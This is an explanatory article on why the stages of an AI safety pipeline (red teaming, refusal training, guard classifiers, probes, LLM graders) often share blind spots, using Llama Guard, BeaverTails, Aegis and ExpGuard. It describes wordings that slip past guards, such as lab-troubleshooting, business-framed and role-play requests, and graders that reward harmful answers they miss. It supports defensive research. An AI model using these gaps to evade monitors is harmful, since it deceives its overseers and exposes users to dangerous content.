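# Correlated blind spots across the stages of a model safety pipeline

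## The stages of a safety pipeline and how they can fail together

A model safety pipeline is the series of steps an AI developer takes to look for harmful behaviour in a language model, build safeguards against it and test those safeguards. Developers usually run several safeguards at once, expecting one to catch what another misses. This works only to the extent that the safeguards miss different things. Two safeguards have correlated blind spots when they miss the same kinds of harmful requests or answers more often than they would if their failures were independent.

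A stage is any step of the pipeline. Some stages build safeguards, some apply them and some score them. A check is a stage, such as a refusal or a filter, that gives a verdict on an input or output.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a user asks for help producing more of a dangerous toxin, but words the request as a routine question about a laboratory method that has stopped working. Red teaming takes place before any user sends this request. People or attacker models, working with the model and a policy on what it must not do, write prompts meant to make it misbehave. A grader, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides which responses count as harmful. The red team then passes on the record of these prompts and responses, called red-team data. If no prompt uses the laboratory wording, or the grader mistakes the answer for harmless chemistry, the data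 will contain no recorded failure of this kind.

Refusal training uses examples of harmful requests and aims to make a model decline all requests of that kind, including ones worded differently from the examples. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the biology examples came from real use, synthetic data and a mixture of the two, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Developers often also use the same red-team data in classifiers and test sets, which is one way several stages can end up with the same gap.

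After release, a user sends the toxin question. An input classifier lets it pass, blocks it or sends it to a slower check. The classifier may be a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. If the question passes, the model receives the conversation and answers or refuses. Training builds the tendency to refuse into the model's weights, whereas a developer can add or remove classifiers without changing the model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but only Fable has classifiers, as the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains.

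If the model answers, an output classifier reads the text of the answer. A probe is a small classifier that instead reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it produces text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic et al., 2026) developed probes alongside output classifiers. OpenAI combines the two approaches on Astra. In higher-risk uses, a suspicious pattern in the activations pauses delivery of the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. A two-tier monitor also checks every conversation. A fast classifier picks out messages on biological, chemical or cybersecurity topics, and a specially trained "safety reasoner" then places the response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

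The evaluation grader runs separately from this traffic. It receives responses to a set of test prompts, labels each response harmful or harmless, and reports a score. Developers often use an LLM judge as the grader, which is a general language model prompted to give verdicts.

Human review comes last. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold in the monitoring systems may go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a person, and the company can then restrict or ban the account. This route depends on the automated checks having flagged something, so a toxin question that they all missed would not reach a reviewer.

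Input classifiers, refusals, output classifiers and probes protect people directly, because a correct verdict stops a harmful answer. Account review also protects people, but after a delay. Evaluation graders and the people who audit their labels only measure protection. A grader's mistakes don't immediately let harmful answers through, but developers use its scores to decide whether a model is fit for release and which weaknesses to fix first.

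A score also depends on which checks were running during the test. OpenAI's main jailbreak evaluations of Astra, which use prompts designed to get around refusals, tested the model without its production safeguards, so the system card describes them as measuring "one layer of robustness". The company's later red teaming attacked the model and its safeguards together.

### Misses, false alarms and blind spots

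The miss rate of a check is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag, or one minus its recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Developers can usually lower one rate by letting the other rise. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra in a safeguarded configuration, found that it refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, which gives a miss rate of 17.1% and a false-positive rate of 4.7%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had rates of 33.8% and 1%, so the miss rate fell by about half while the false-positive rate rose almost fivefold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned users that the company's systems might sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

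The figure that matters for a set of checks is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every check misses. Where any one check can block a request, this is the share that gets through. SecureBio's 17.1% is a figure of this type, since SecureBio tested a safeguarded configuration as a whole. It still depends on a grader, because a jury of models decided which evasive answers counted as refusals. SecureBio had also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's answers other than refusals varied considerably in risk.

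OpenAI's own tests of the model's biology responses, without the monitors, gave much better results, with 99.8% safe on severe prompts and 97.0% on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Adding checks that can block should not let more through on identical requests, so the gap most likely reflects differences in the requests, the line between harmful and harmless, or the grading.

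A blind spot is a class of harmful inputs or outputs that a check systematically misses, and a miss rate alone does not reveal one. A classifier that misses one harmful request in ten at random has a miss rate of 10% and no blind spot. A second classifier might catch every direct request for toxin production but miss every one worded as laboratory troubleshooting. If a tenth of the test set uses that wording, the second classifier's miss rate is also 10%. Users who learned which wording works could get past the second classifier every time, while the first would still catch about nine in ten of their requests. The second classifier would also score perfectly on a test set that left the wording out.

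### Multiplying miss rates

The standard argument for layering checks is that their miss rates multiply if their misses are independent. Suppose two such checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, and either can block a request by itself. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the first check misses 100, and the second misses 10 of those, so the joint miss rate is 1%.

The general rule needs no assumption of independence:

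joint miss rate = (miss rate of the first check) × (share of the first check's misses that the second also misses)

If the checks are independent, the last term equals the second check's ordinary miss rate. If the second check instead misses half of what the first misses, the calculation becomes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and five times as many harmful requests get through as under independence. The table gives four cases for the same 1,000 requests, and in every case each check misses exactly 100 of them.

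| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Both miss | Only the second misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| One in ten (independence) | 10 | 90 | 1% |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 0 | 10% |

A developer who tested the checks separately would report the same two scores, 10% and 10%, in all four rows. To tell the rows apart, the developer would need a record of which requests each check missed.

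The more checks a pipeline has, the larger the error can be from wrongly assuming that they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, they all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single technique.

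Multiplying miss rates also works only for checks that can each block a request on their own. In a two-tier monitor like OpenAI's, the second tier examines only what the first has flagged, so the whole monitor misses anything the first tier misses. Each added check that can block requests also blocks more harmless ones. If two independent checks each flag 2% of harmless requests and either can block, together they block just under 4%. A layer that repeats an earlier layer's misses therefore adds false positives but little protection.

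A shared blind spot lets more harmful answers reach users, and it may also keep the evaluation from showing this. In the example above, 50 harmful answers reach users, compared with the 10 expected if the checks failed independently. Suppose a developer tests the assembled pipeline on those 1,000 requests and a grader reads the 50 harmful answers. If the grader recognises them all, it reports a failure rate of 5%, and the developer learns that the checks' failures overlap. If the grader has much the same weakness as the two checks, it might label 40 of the answers harmless and report a rate of 1%. That matches the prediction for independent checks, so the test would seem to confirm that they fail independently.

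Either harm can occur without the other. Filters may share a blind spot that a good grader detects, and a poor grader can miss the failures of a single filter. Developers are worst off when both occur, because they do not see the failures that would have prompted a repair.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Engineers call the layering strategy defence in depth. It uses several protections against the same failure, so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Nuclear plants, for example, rely on dependable normal operation, backed by surveillance and emergency response. Dung and Mai point out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both adopted the idea for AI, and they argue that no known safety technique is reliable enough to use alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, notes that the strategy depends on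 the protections being independent.

The usual picture of the strategy is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up and a hazard passes through every slice. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes a version in which the holes open and close at random. Read this way, the model is another form of the multiplication argument.

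The holes in real barriers often have a common cause. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US agency for health-care research, gives the example of three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient: the marking of X-rays, the surgeon's signature on the correct site, and a final review of the records in the operating room. An emergency can weaken all three at once. A hurried technologist may mislabel the film, the patient may be unconscious when the surgeon should be confirming the site, and there may be no time to review the records. Accident analysts call this a common failure mode. The entry describes such alignments of holes in health care as distressingly common and attributes them to conditions such as bad work schedules and equipment that varies from place to place.

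Perneger compares several versions of Reason's Swiss cheese model and finds that the 1997 version included workplace factors acting on the barriers, while the familiar 2000 version dropped these causal pathways. The earlier version therefore had an obvious place to show one cause behind several holes. In a safety pipeline, that cause might be a shared set of training examples or a shared grader. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers in order "to decorrelate our safeguards". Whether separate training achieves this has to be tested.

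Dung and Mai examined how far AI alignment techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They judged whether each of seven techniques was vulnerable to each of seven failure modes. The techniques ranged from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses human ratings to train a model, to proposals for AI systems that explain and predict but do not act. The failure modes included sudden jumps in capability, models that feign good behaviour during training, collusion between AI systems, and training that generalises poorly to new situations.

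The techniques that need few extra resources and fit current training methods share the most failure modes. RLHF, its variant with feedback from an AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, have five of the seven failure modes in common. The last two also share a sixth, collusion. Representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts, has only two of the seven. Dung and Mai therefore suggest pairing it with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. At least one of these two techniques avoids each listed failure mode except bad generalization, which affects six of the seven techniques. More broadly, they advise valuing a technique partly for failing under different conditions from the others, even if it fails somewhat more often.

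Dung and Mai call their conceptual analysis exploratory. They ran no experiment, and their table records whether a technique is vulnerable to a condition, not how often that condition arises or how often the technique then fails, so a joint miss rate can't be calculated from it. Some entries are also unsettled. For example, the table marks iterated amplification, a method in which a human breaks hard tasks into parts for AI systems, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text describes both as risks. The comparison covers ways of training a model and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, so it is more relevant to refusal training than to the filters and graders later in the pipeline.

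At least one study has directly measured whether safeguards around a language model fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports tests of a stack of seven safeguards and concludes that they did not, though the experiment could not attribute the dependence to particular pairs of mechanisms.

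## How one red-team dataset ends up in several stages

Red-team data is expensive, so developers tend to use it more than once. Anthropic paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for the attacks it released in 2022, not counting the much larger cost of engineering and computing. The same attacks can supply examples for refusal training, for a safety classifier and for the test of both. Any kind of attack the red team never tried will then be missing from all three.

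### From attack log to test set

A raw attack log contains conversations with a model, often with the attacker's rating of how well each attempt worked. The developer first removes broken records, personal information and near-duplicates. Annotators then label each prompt or response according to a policy that lists the forbidden categories and defines what is unacceptable in each. The developer splits the labelled examples into training and test sets.

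For refusal training, the developer pairs a harmful prompt with a response that declines it, or ranks two responses to teach the model to prefer the safer one. A classifier learns from labeled prompts, with or without responses. A grader's rubric, the instructions for deciding what counts as harmful, can reuse the policy's categories and take worked examples from the log. The test set may need only the prompts, because the model under test generates new responses.

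Every copy of the dataset keeps the attackers' topics, wording and language. The conversations can get shorter but not longer, and a developer who keeps only the first message of each one loses any attack that builds up gradually. The labels use the same policy categories in every later use, so a harm that the policy does not mention may be labeled "safe" in both the training and the test data.

If no attacker wrote anything like the toxin question worded as laboratory troubleshooting, then cleaning, relabelling and splitting the dataset can't add it. Someone would have to write or generate new prompts. Such a question can also be removed during cleaning. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for finance, medicine and law. They used three language models to sort each newly generated prompt into a harm category, and discarded the prompt if no two models gave the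 same category. This removed 2% of the financial prompts and 8% of the medical ones. The training and test sets both came from the remaining prompts, so both lack the cases that were most ambiguous to the labelling models.

### Anthropic's 2022 attacks

Many public safety datasets derive from one collection, released with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models by 324 crowdworkers in the United States. Workers were asked to hold an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one.

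Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model that scores how harmless a reply is. The company used the scores to train one type of chat model and to select replies from another, then used the same preference model to measure how well attacks on both had worked. One set of human judgements was therefore already both training data and the basis of a grader.

The reuse did make the models safer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating preference and chat models about once a week with new feedback. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, cites the earlier finding that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were significantly more harmless than those trained only on helpfulness data.

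The attacks were less varied than one might expect from their number. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of them. Some workers reused a template to ask for an insulting term for one group after another, because the platform paid by the task. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. When reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common tags, while self-harm and terrorism were much rarer.

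Ganguli and colleagues reported several limitations of their dataset. They saw no attacks that asked for harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. In informal tests they had found "roleplay attacks", in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character, but the released data included none. They were unsure whether the workers knew enough chemistry or weapons engineering to judge answers on those subjects. They released the data partly so that others could build safety classifiers from it, and several groups did.

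### The datasets built from it

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first guard models. Its developers took only the first prompt of each conversation in Anthropic's data. An internal Llama model wrote new responses, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's in-house red team labelled the prompts and responses. The developers randomly split the 13,997 labelled prompt-response pairs, using three quarters for training and one quarter for evaluation. Of the prompts, 3,915 concerned criminal planning and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. The evaluation set would therefore include about 22 prompts on suicide or self-harm, too few to show much about how the model handles the subject.

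*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also kept only opening questions, drawn from Anthropic's red-team set and one other source. The prompts averaged about 14 words. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 labelled entries but only 16,851 distinct prompts, about 20 entries per prompt. The team used a smaller version to train both a safer chat model and the models meant to check it: a moderation classifier and two models that score responses for helpfulness and harm.

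In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) paired prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data with responses from a Mistral model, then trained Llama Guard further on the result. Llama Guard had already been trained on Anthropic's prompts, so the new guard had learned from them twice. On the Aegis test set, the extra training barely changed the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 93.0 to 94.1 out of 100. This score measures how well a model ranks harmful cases above harmless ones, wherever the cut-off lies. F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged cases that really are harmful) at a fixed cut-off, rose from 62 to 85 in the version that treated ambiguous cases as unsafe. The extra training seems mostly to have moved the line between safe and unsafe. Two guards with a shared training history can therefore disagree on many verdicts and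 still rank cases in much the same order.

The follow-up dataset, *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), added 5,200 artificial refusals and prompts from three other collections, including one of jailbreaks that users had shared online. Three language models labelled many of the responses. The team chose those models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, a guard model from Allen AI. The choice of graders can therefore depend on an earlier model, independently of where the prompts came from.

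ExpGuard used Anthropic's data both directly and through Aegis 2.0. Choi and colleagues started with 42,537 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 30,007 from Aegis 2.0, then removed any that closely resembled another. This eliminated 85% of the Anthropic prompts, leaving 6,427. Some of those removed may have repeated prompts already in the Aegis 2.0 set, so the 85% probably overstates the repetition within Anthropic's data. Even so, the number of examples in a safety dataset is a poor guide to how many different attacks it contains.

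| Dataset | Where its prompts came from | What its builders added | Training use | Testing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks (2022) | US crowdworkers | Choices between pairs of replies | Preference model and chat models | The preference model scored the attacks |
| Llama Guard (2023) | First prompts from Anthropic's data | New responses and labels in six harm categories | About 10,500 pairs for the guard | About 3,500 pairs |
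| BeaverTails (2023) | First questions from Anthropic's data and one other set | Responses from Alpaca-7B and labels in 14 harm categories | A classifier, two scoring models and a chat model | 3,021 pairs, now a public benchmark |
| Aegis (2024) | Anthropic's harmlessness data | Mistral responses and human labels | Further training of Llama Guard and another model | 1,199 cases |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | Anthropic's data and three other sets | Mistral responses, artificial refusals and labels from a jury of models | A guard based on Llama 3.1 | 1,984 cases, now a public benchmark |
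| ExpGuard (2026) | Anthropic's data, Aegis 2.0, real user chats and generated prompts | New responses and labels from three models | 56,653 examples for the guard | 2,275 specialist cases |

The datasets also overlap at the testing stage. Choi and colleagues tested ExpGuard on eight public benchmarks, including BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0. They found that 18.6% of the examples in their own dataset closely matched something in BeaverTails, compared with 5.1% for the data behind WildGuard, and attributed the difference to "shared data lineage". They compared whole datasets, so the figure does not measure how much of the BeaverTails test set ExpGuard had effectively seen in training. Another of the eight benchmarks, SafeRLHF, draws on the same pool of prompts as BeaverTails, so good scores on both are weaker evidence than good scores on two unrelated benchmarks.

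### Why a random split keeps the gaps

Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets gives a fair estimate of how a classifier will handle more cases like those it trained on. If 2% of the examples use laboratory wording, about 2% of each set will use it. But if no examples use that wording, the classifier isn't trained or tested on it, and a larger dataset from the same source would not help.

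A gap in shared training data can make two checks fail on the same requests. Suppose two classifiers train on data that lacks one kind of harmful request. Each misses 60% of requests of that kind and 5% of the kinds in the data, and their misses are independent within each kind. A test set split from the same data also lacks that kind, so the developer measures a 5% miss rate for each classifier and a joint miss rate of 0.25%.

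After release, one harmful request in five is of the missing kind:

miss rate of each classifier = (0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 16%

joint miss rate = (0.8 × 0.25%) + (0.2 × 36%) = 7.4%

The joint rate is about 30 times the rate implied by the test, and almost three times the 2.6% that a developer would get by multiplying the two classifiers' true miss rates of 16%. The classifiers' errors are correlated overall simply because the same fifth of the requests is hard for both.

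A random split can put near-duplicate prompts, such as two versions of one template, in both the training and test sets, which inflates the classifier's test score. Splitting by prompt-response pair can even put the same prompt in both sets with different responses. Removing near-duplicates makes the score a more accurate measure of performance on familiar attacks, but it doesn't add the kinds of attack that the dataset lacks. Splitting by source or date can reveal some of these gaps.

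ExpGuard's own specialist test has the same limitation, because it comes from the same pool of 22,182 generated prompts as the specialist part of the training data. ExpGuard scored an F1 of 93.3 on the test prompts, compared with WildGuard's 84.4, but WildGuard had not trained on that generator's output. Bank employees checked the labels of the financial cases, which makes those labels more trustworthy but does not widen the range of prompts.

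### How much shared origin affects scores

Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard, leaving out one part of its data each time. Without the human-written prompts, which came from Anthropic's data and Aegis 2.0, its average F1 on the public benchmarks fell from 85.7 to 81.3 for prompts and from 78.5 to 73.9 for responses, while its scores on the specialist test hardly changed. Without the specialist data, its prompt score fell from 93.3 to 85.3 on the specialist test and by less than a point on the public benchmarks.

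Each part of the data therefore helped mainly on tests that resembled it. This could happen if shared origin raises scores, but subject matter could explain it equally well, since the human-written prompts and the public benchmarks both cover general harms. The human-written prompts also made up about half of the training set, so removing them left much less training data.

Another ExpGuard experiment changed fewer things at once. ExpGuard's training responses came from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, and the Aegis 2.0 responses came from a closely related model. The team replaced its generator with a stronger Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and kept the balance of safe and unsafe labels the same. ExpGuard's response score on Aegis 2.0 dropped from 82.7 to 70.5, while its score on the specialist test rose from 92.7 to 94.5.

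The researchers attributed the drop to style, since smaller or older models had written the responses in many public benchmarks. They kept the weaker generator so that ExpGuard would do well on both kinds of test. This was a reasonable choice for a public release, but it let the benchmarks influence the training data even without anyone copying test examples. It also means a classifier may learn to recognise how one model writes harmful answers and then do worse when a newer model writes them.

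### Developers' accounts of reuse

Some developers describe reusing red-team data as part of their normal process. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how work with outside experts can inform the company's evaluations and risk assessments. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, staff review the examples after a red-teaming campaign. They decide whether each one falls under an existing policy and whether it breaks that policy, or whether the company needs a new one. Once they have checked the data's quality, they can use it for "repeatable, automated evaluations for future model updates". OpenAI used this approach to prepare its o1 models for release.

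The policy review is a useful safeguard because it lets a campaign add categories as well as fill existing ones. The automated evaluations still consist of attacks that earlier campaigns found. They are good at showing whether an old weakness has returned, and they make models easy to compare because each new model gets the same questions, but they can't reveal a weakness that nobody has found yet.

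The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which are attack methods that work across many harmful requests, against OpenAI's monitoring systems. In an account of its work with government testers, OpenAI says it strengthened its monitoring by "improving and measuring it against" these jailbreaks, so it used the same attacks for repair and for testing. A high score after such work is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported problems, but much weaker evidence that its monitoring will catch new jailbreaks, unless the company kept some of the set out of the repair work.

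Reuse isn't universal. Meta's in-house red team labelled the Llama Guard data, but Inan and colleagues state that the data and process were separate from red teaming for production models. Even so, teams with separate processes can still have the same gaps if they each download the same public dataset.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

If guard models and benchmarks draw on the same public material, guards should do worse on prompts from elsewhere. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% correct, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. All nine models for which Young gives separate figures did worse on the new prompts.

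Young suggests that the guards may have trained on the public prompts (contamination), but concedes that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differed in kind from the public ones. One public prompt asks for a script that takes over people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. A guard could flag the first and let the second through without having memorised anything. The second is also close to harmless as written, so some of the recorded errors may depend on where the policy draws the line between harmless and harmful prompts.

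The public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 500 of 1,300 compared with 10 of 145 in the new set, so a guard that let nearly everything through would score far better on the public set. The last two columns of the table give estimates of how well each guard did on the harmful prompts in each set, based on Young's overall results for harmful prompts. The estimates are ranges because Young does not break down the results for the ten harmless new prompts.

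| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

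The estimates use Young's stated total of 510 harmless prompts. The rows of the same dataset table add up to 610, but only 510 fits the reported accuracy scores. In these estimates, LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop of 26 points disappears, because it recognised only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. The drops for the three strongest guards remain very large, and the margin of error for the new prompts, about 8 points, is too small to explain them.

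Results within the public set weaken the case for contamination as the main cause. Across the guards, error rates ranged from 9% to 28% by category on the direct requests in JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, but were about 55% to 57% on jailbreaks collected from the internet. Many of those jailbreaks had circulated since 2022 or 2023, so being public did not make them easy to catch. The kind of prompt clearly matters a great deal and could explain most of Qwen3Guard's drop. To separate its effect from that of contamination, a researcher would need new prompts that match the public ones in topic, directness and difficulty.

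Under either explanation, the public score overstates a guard's protection against requests in professional language. Adding more of these guards would not have helped much with Young's 28 business-framed prompts. Across all the guards, the error rate on these prompts was 96.8%. That means at most nine verdicts were correct, so at least 19 of the 28 prompts got past every guard.

### A published prompt that models fail

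People usually worry that contamination makes models look safer than they are. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, Aithos argues that contamination can also make models behave worse. The group took a scenario published in November 2023 in which a model can trade on inside information. It wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 in each of four length groups, and ran every prompt 100 times on each model.

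Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Qwen 3 almost never broke the rule on much shorter variants and rarely did on much longer ones, but broke it in about 31% of runs on the published prompt. LLaMA 3.3 almost never broke it on much shorter variants, but did in more than 85% of runs on the published prompt. For much longer variants, the write-up reports almost perfect refusal by LLaMA 3.3 in one place and a high rate of violations in another.

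Aithos proposes that exposure to the prompt in training may have created a narrow blind spot in the two newer models. It does not show that either model trained on the prompt, and some of its results point to other causes. Qwen 3 failed about as often on reworded variants of similar length, which suggests that length or structure mattered more than the exact text. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst around the published version, although its training data ended before the prompt was published. Aithos suggests that the prompt's combination of length, structure and framing may itself draw out bad behaviour. This would be unsurprising, because the original researchers published the prompt as an example of GPT-4 misbehaving.

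The experiment more firmly supports the simpler point that testing with a single prompt can give a misleading picture of a model's safety. Qwen 3 would look unsafe in nearly a third of cases if tested only with the published prompt, but almost perfectly safe if tested only with a much shorter version. A developer who copies one well-known prompt into several test sets will get the same unrepresentative result from each.

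### Shared data and joint misses

Two of these studies count errors that several guards made on the same prompts. Young found 291 prompts, about a fifth of the total, that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. Most were role-play jailbreaks or requests framed as research. Anthropic's 2022 release lacked role-play attacks, but that may not be why the guards failed on them, because later datasets such as Aegis 2.0 added jailbreaks of this kind. Choi and colleagues found that at least three of four existing guards misjudged 14.4% of the prompts in ExpGuard's specialist test. Two of those four were versions of Aegis, both built on Llama Guard.

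Neither count can separate the effect of shared data from the effect of prompts that are hard for any guard. A direct experiment would train one pair of classifiers on the same red-team data and another pair on data from different sources, matched for size and quality. It would then test all four on prompts from a separate source and record which prompts each classifier missed. If the first pair had more misses in common than the second, despite similar individual miss rates, the shared data would be the likely cause. None of the studies described here did this. ExpGuard comes closest because it changed the response generator, which varied how closely the training data resembled the test data, but it measured the scores of one guard at a time.

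## How a shared grader hides failures during data collection and training

New attacks can fill the gaps in a red-team dataset only if a grader detects the failures they cause. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes prompts for a target model, and the developer keeps only the prompts whose answers the grader labels harmful. If the grader labels a full answer to the toxin question as ordinary chemistry, the developer discards a successful attack.

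### The original loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this loop at DeepMind. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the attacks, and a much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies, graded the results.

The attacker wrote 500,000 questions, and the classifier labelled 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. The team then used the classifier's output to choose examples for the attacker to imitate, select questions for fine-tuning the attacker, and reward it in reinforcement learning. They also used the same classifier to measure how well each version of the attacker worked. If just 1% of the other 481,556 replies were offensive, the classifier missed about 4,800 offensive replies, about a quarter as many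 as it found.

Reinforcement learning strengthens this selection. The attacker's reward rose with the classifier's estimate that a reply was offensive, so training did not reward the attacker for finding offensive replies that the classifier would miss. The most aggressively trained attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

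Perez and colleagues warned that a flawed classifier could miss whole failure modes. They suggested lowering the threshold for calling a reply harmful, though this would produce more false positives. A lower threshold would catch failures that the classifier scores just below the original threshold, but not those it confidently rates as harmless.

False positives are easier to find because the developer keeps the supposed successes, which someone can read. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that manual checks in early tests found that rewarded "wins" could overstate the number of real violations. Possible causes include judge errors and correct refusals that the pipeline scored as successful attacks. Reading the wins can't uncover a failure that the grader missed.

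### One classifier in several roles

Newer systems train the attacker and the target together, which gives the grader more influence. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a prompt and the defender answers it. The guard model WildGuard then labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal, and these labels determine both players' rewards. The team also used its classifiers to filter an extra fine-tuning dataset, and WildGuard scored some of the final tests.

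The attacker loses reward if WildGuard labels the rewritten prompt differently from the original. This keeps the attacker from turning harmful prompts into harmless ones, but it also penalises the attacker for disguising a harmful prompt so well that WildGuard labels it harmless. The defender gains reward for answering prompts that WildGuard labels harmless and loses reward for refusing them. If WildGuard misses the harm in both the prompt and the answer, training rewards the defender for giving a harmful answer, so the blind spot can add failures to the model as well as leave old ones in place.

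The method's mathematical guarantee also depends on the grader. Liu and colleagues treat training as a game in which the defender tries to raise the reward and the attacker tries to lower it. An unsafe answer scores −1 and a plain refusal scores 0. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, every answer scores at least 0. If some prompt led to an answer scoring −1, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything. The proof only rules out answers that the reward model scores as unsafe, so an unsafe answer that it scores at 0 or above can still occur at equilibrium.

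Liu and colleagues considered whether the model had merely learned to satisfy WildGuard. They trained another version with a different guard, Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some that WildGuard scored. If training had mainly exploited WildGuard's quirks, the WildGuard-trained version should have done better on the measures WildGuard scored. Results also improved under other judges. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate of one automated attack method fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, as scored by a separate classifier. The success rate of multi-turn attacks, as scored by GPT-4o, fell only from 76% to 66%.

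This is good evidence that the model became safer, but it doesn't show that WildGuard's misses had no effect, because different guards can miss the same requests. In Young's tests, versions of both WildGuard and Qwen3Guard missed more than half of the harmful new prompts. Liu and colleagues also cite gains on benchmarks with predefined labels. Those labels show which prompts are harmful, but a classifier or another grader still has to decide whether the model refused them.

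*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used Llama Guard 2 in a similar way. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 starting points, and the target answered each prompt five times. Llama Guard 2 labelled the resulting 125,000 answers, and its labels determined the training examples for both models. The target learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled safe and the other unsafe, so a harmful answer mislabelled as safe could enter the data as the preferred one. Over three rounds, the attack success rate on the project's own test set fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Diao and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on Llama Guard 2 and advise adding human evaluation or a more specialised model for use in specific domains.

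A developer can also keep training the grader. In *TriPlay-RL*, by Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), an evaluator rewards the attacker and defender, then learns from their exchanges. Several other models vote on the labels, and the data includes both failed and successful attacks. The evaluator can therefore learn to recognise a failure it used to miss, provided most of the voters recognise it.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-5.2, not their own evaluator, to judge the trained attacker. The success rate of their largest attacker against one Qwen model rose from 21.8% to 67.8%, so the attacker had learned more than how to score well with their evaluator. Their test of the evaluator itself was less demanding because it kept only examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

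### Flagged traffic and verification bias

The same selection can happen after release, when people review only the conversations a monitor has flagged. The cases they confirm may then become training data for the next monitor, and that data will again contain few examples of what the old one missed.

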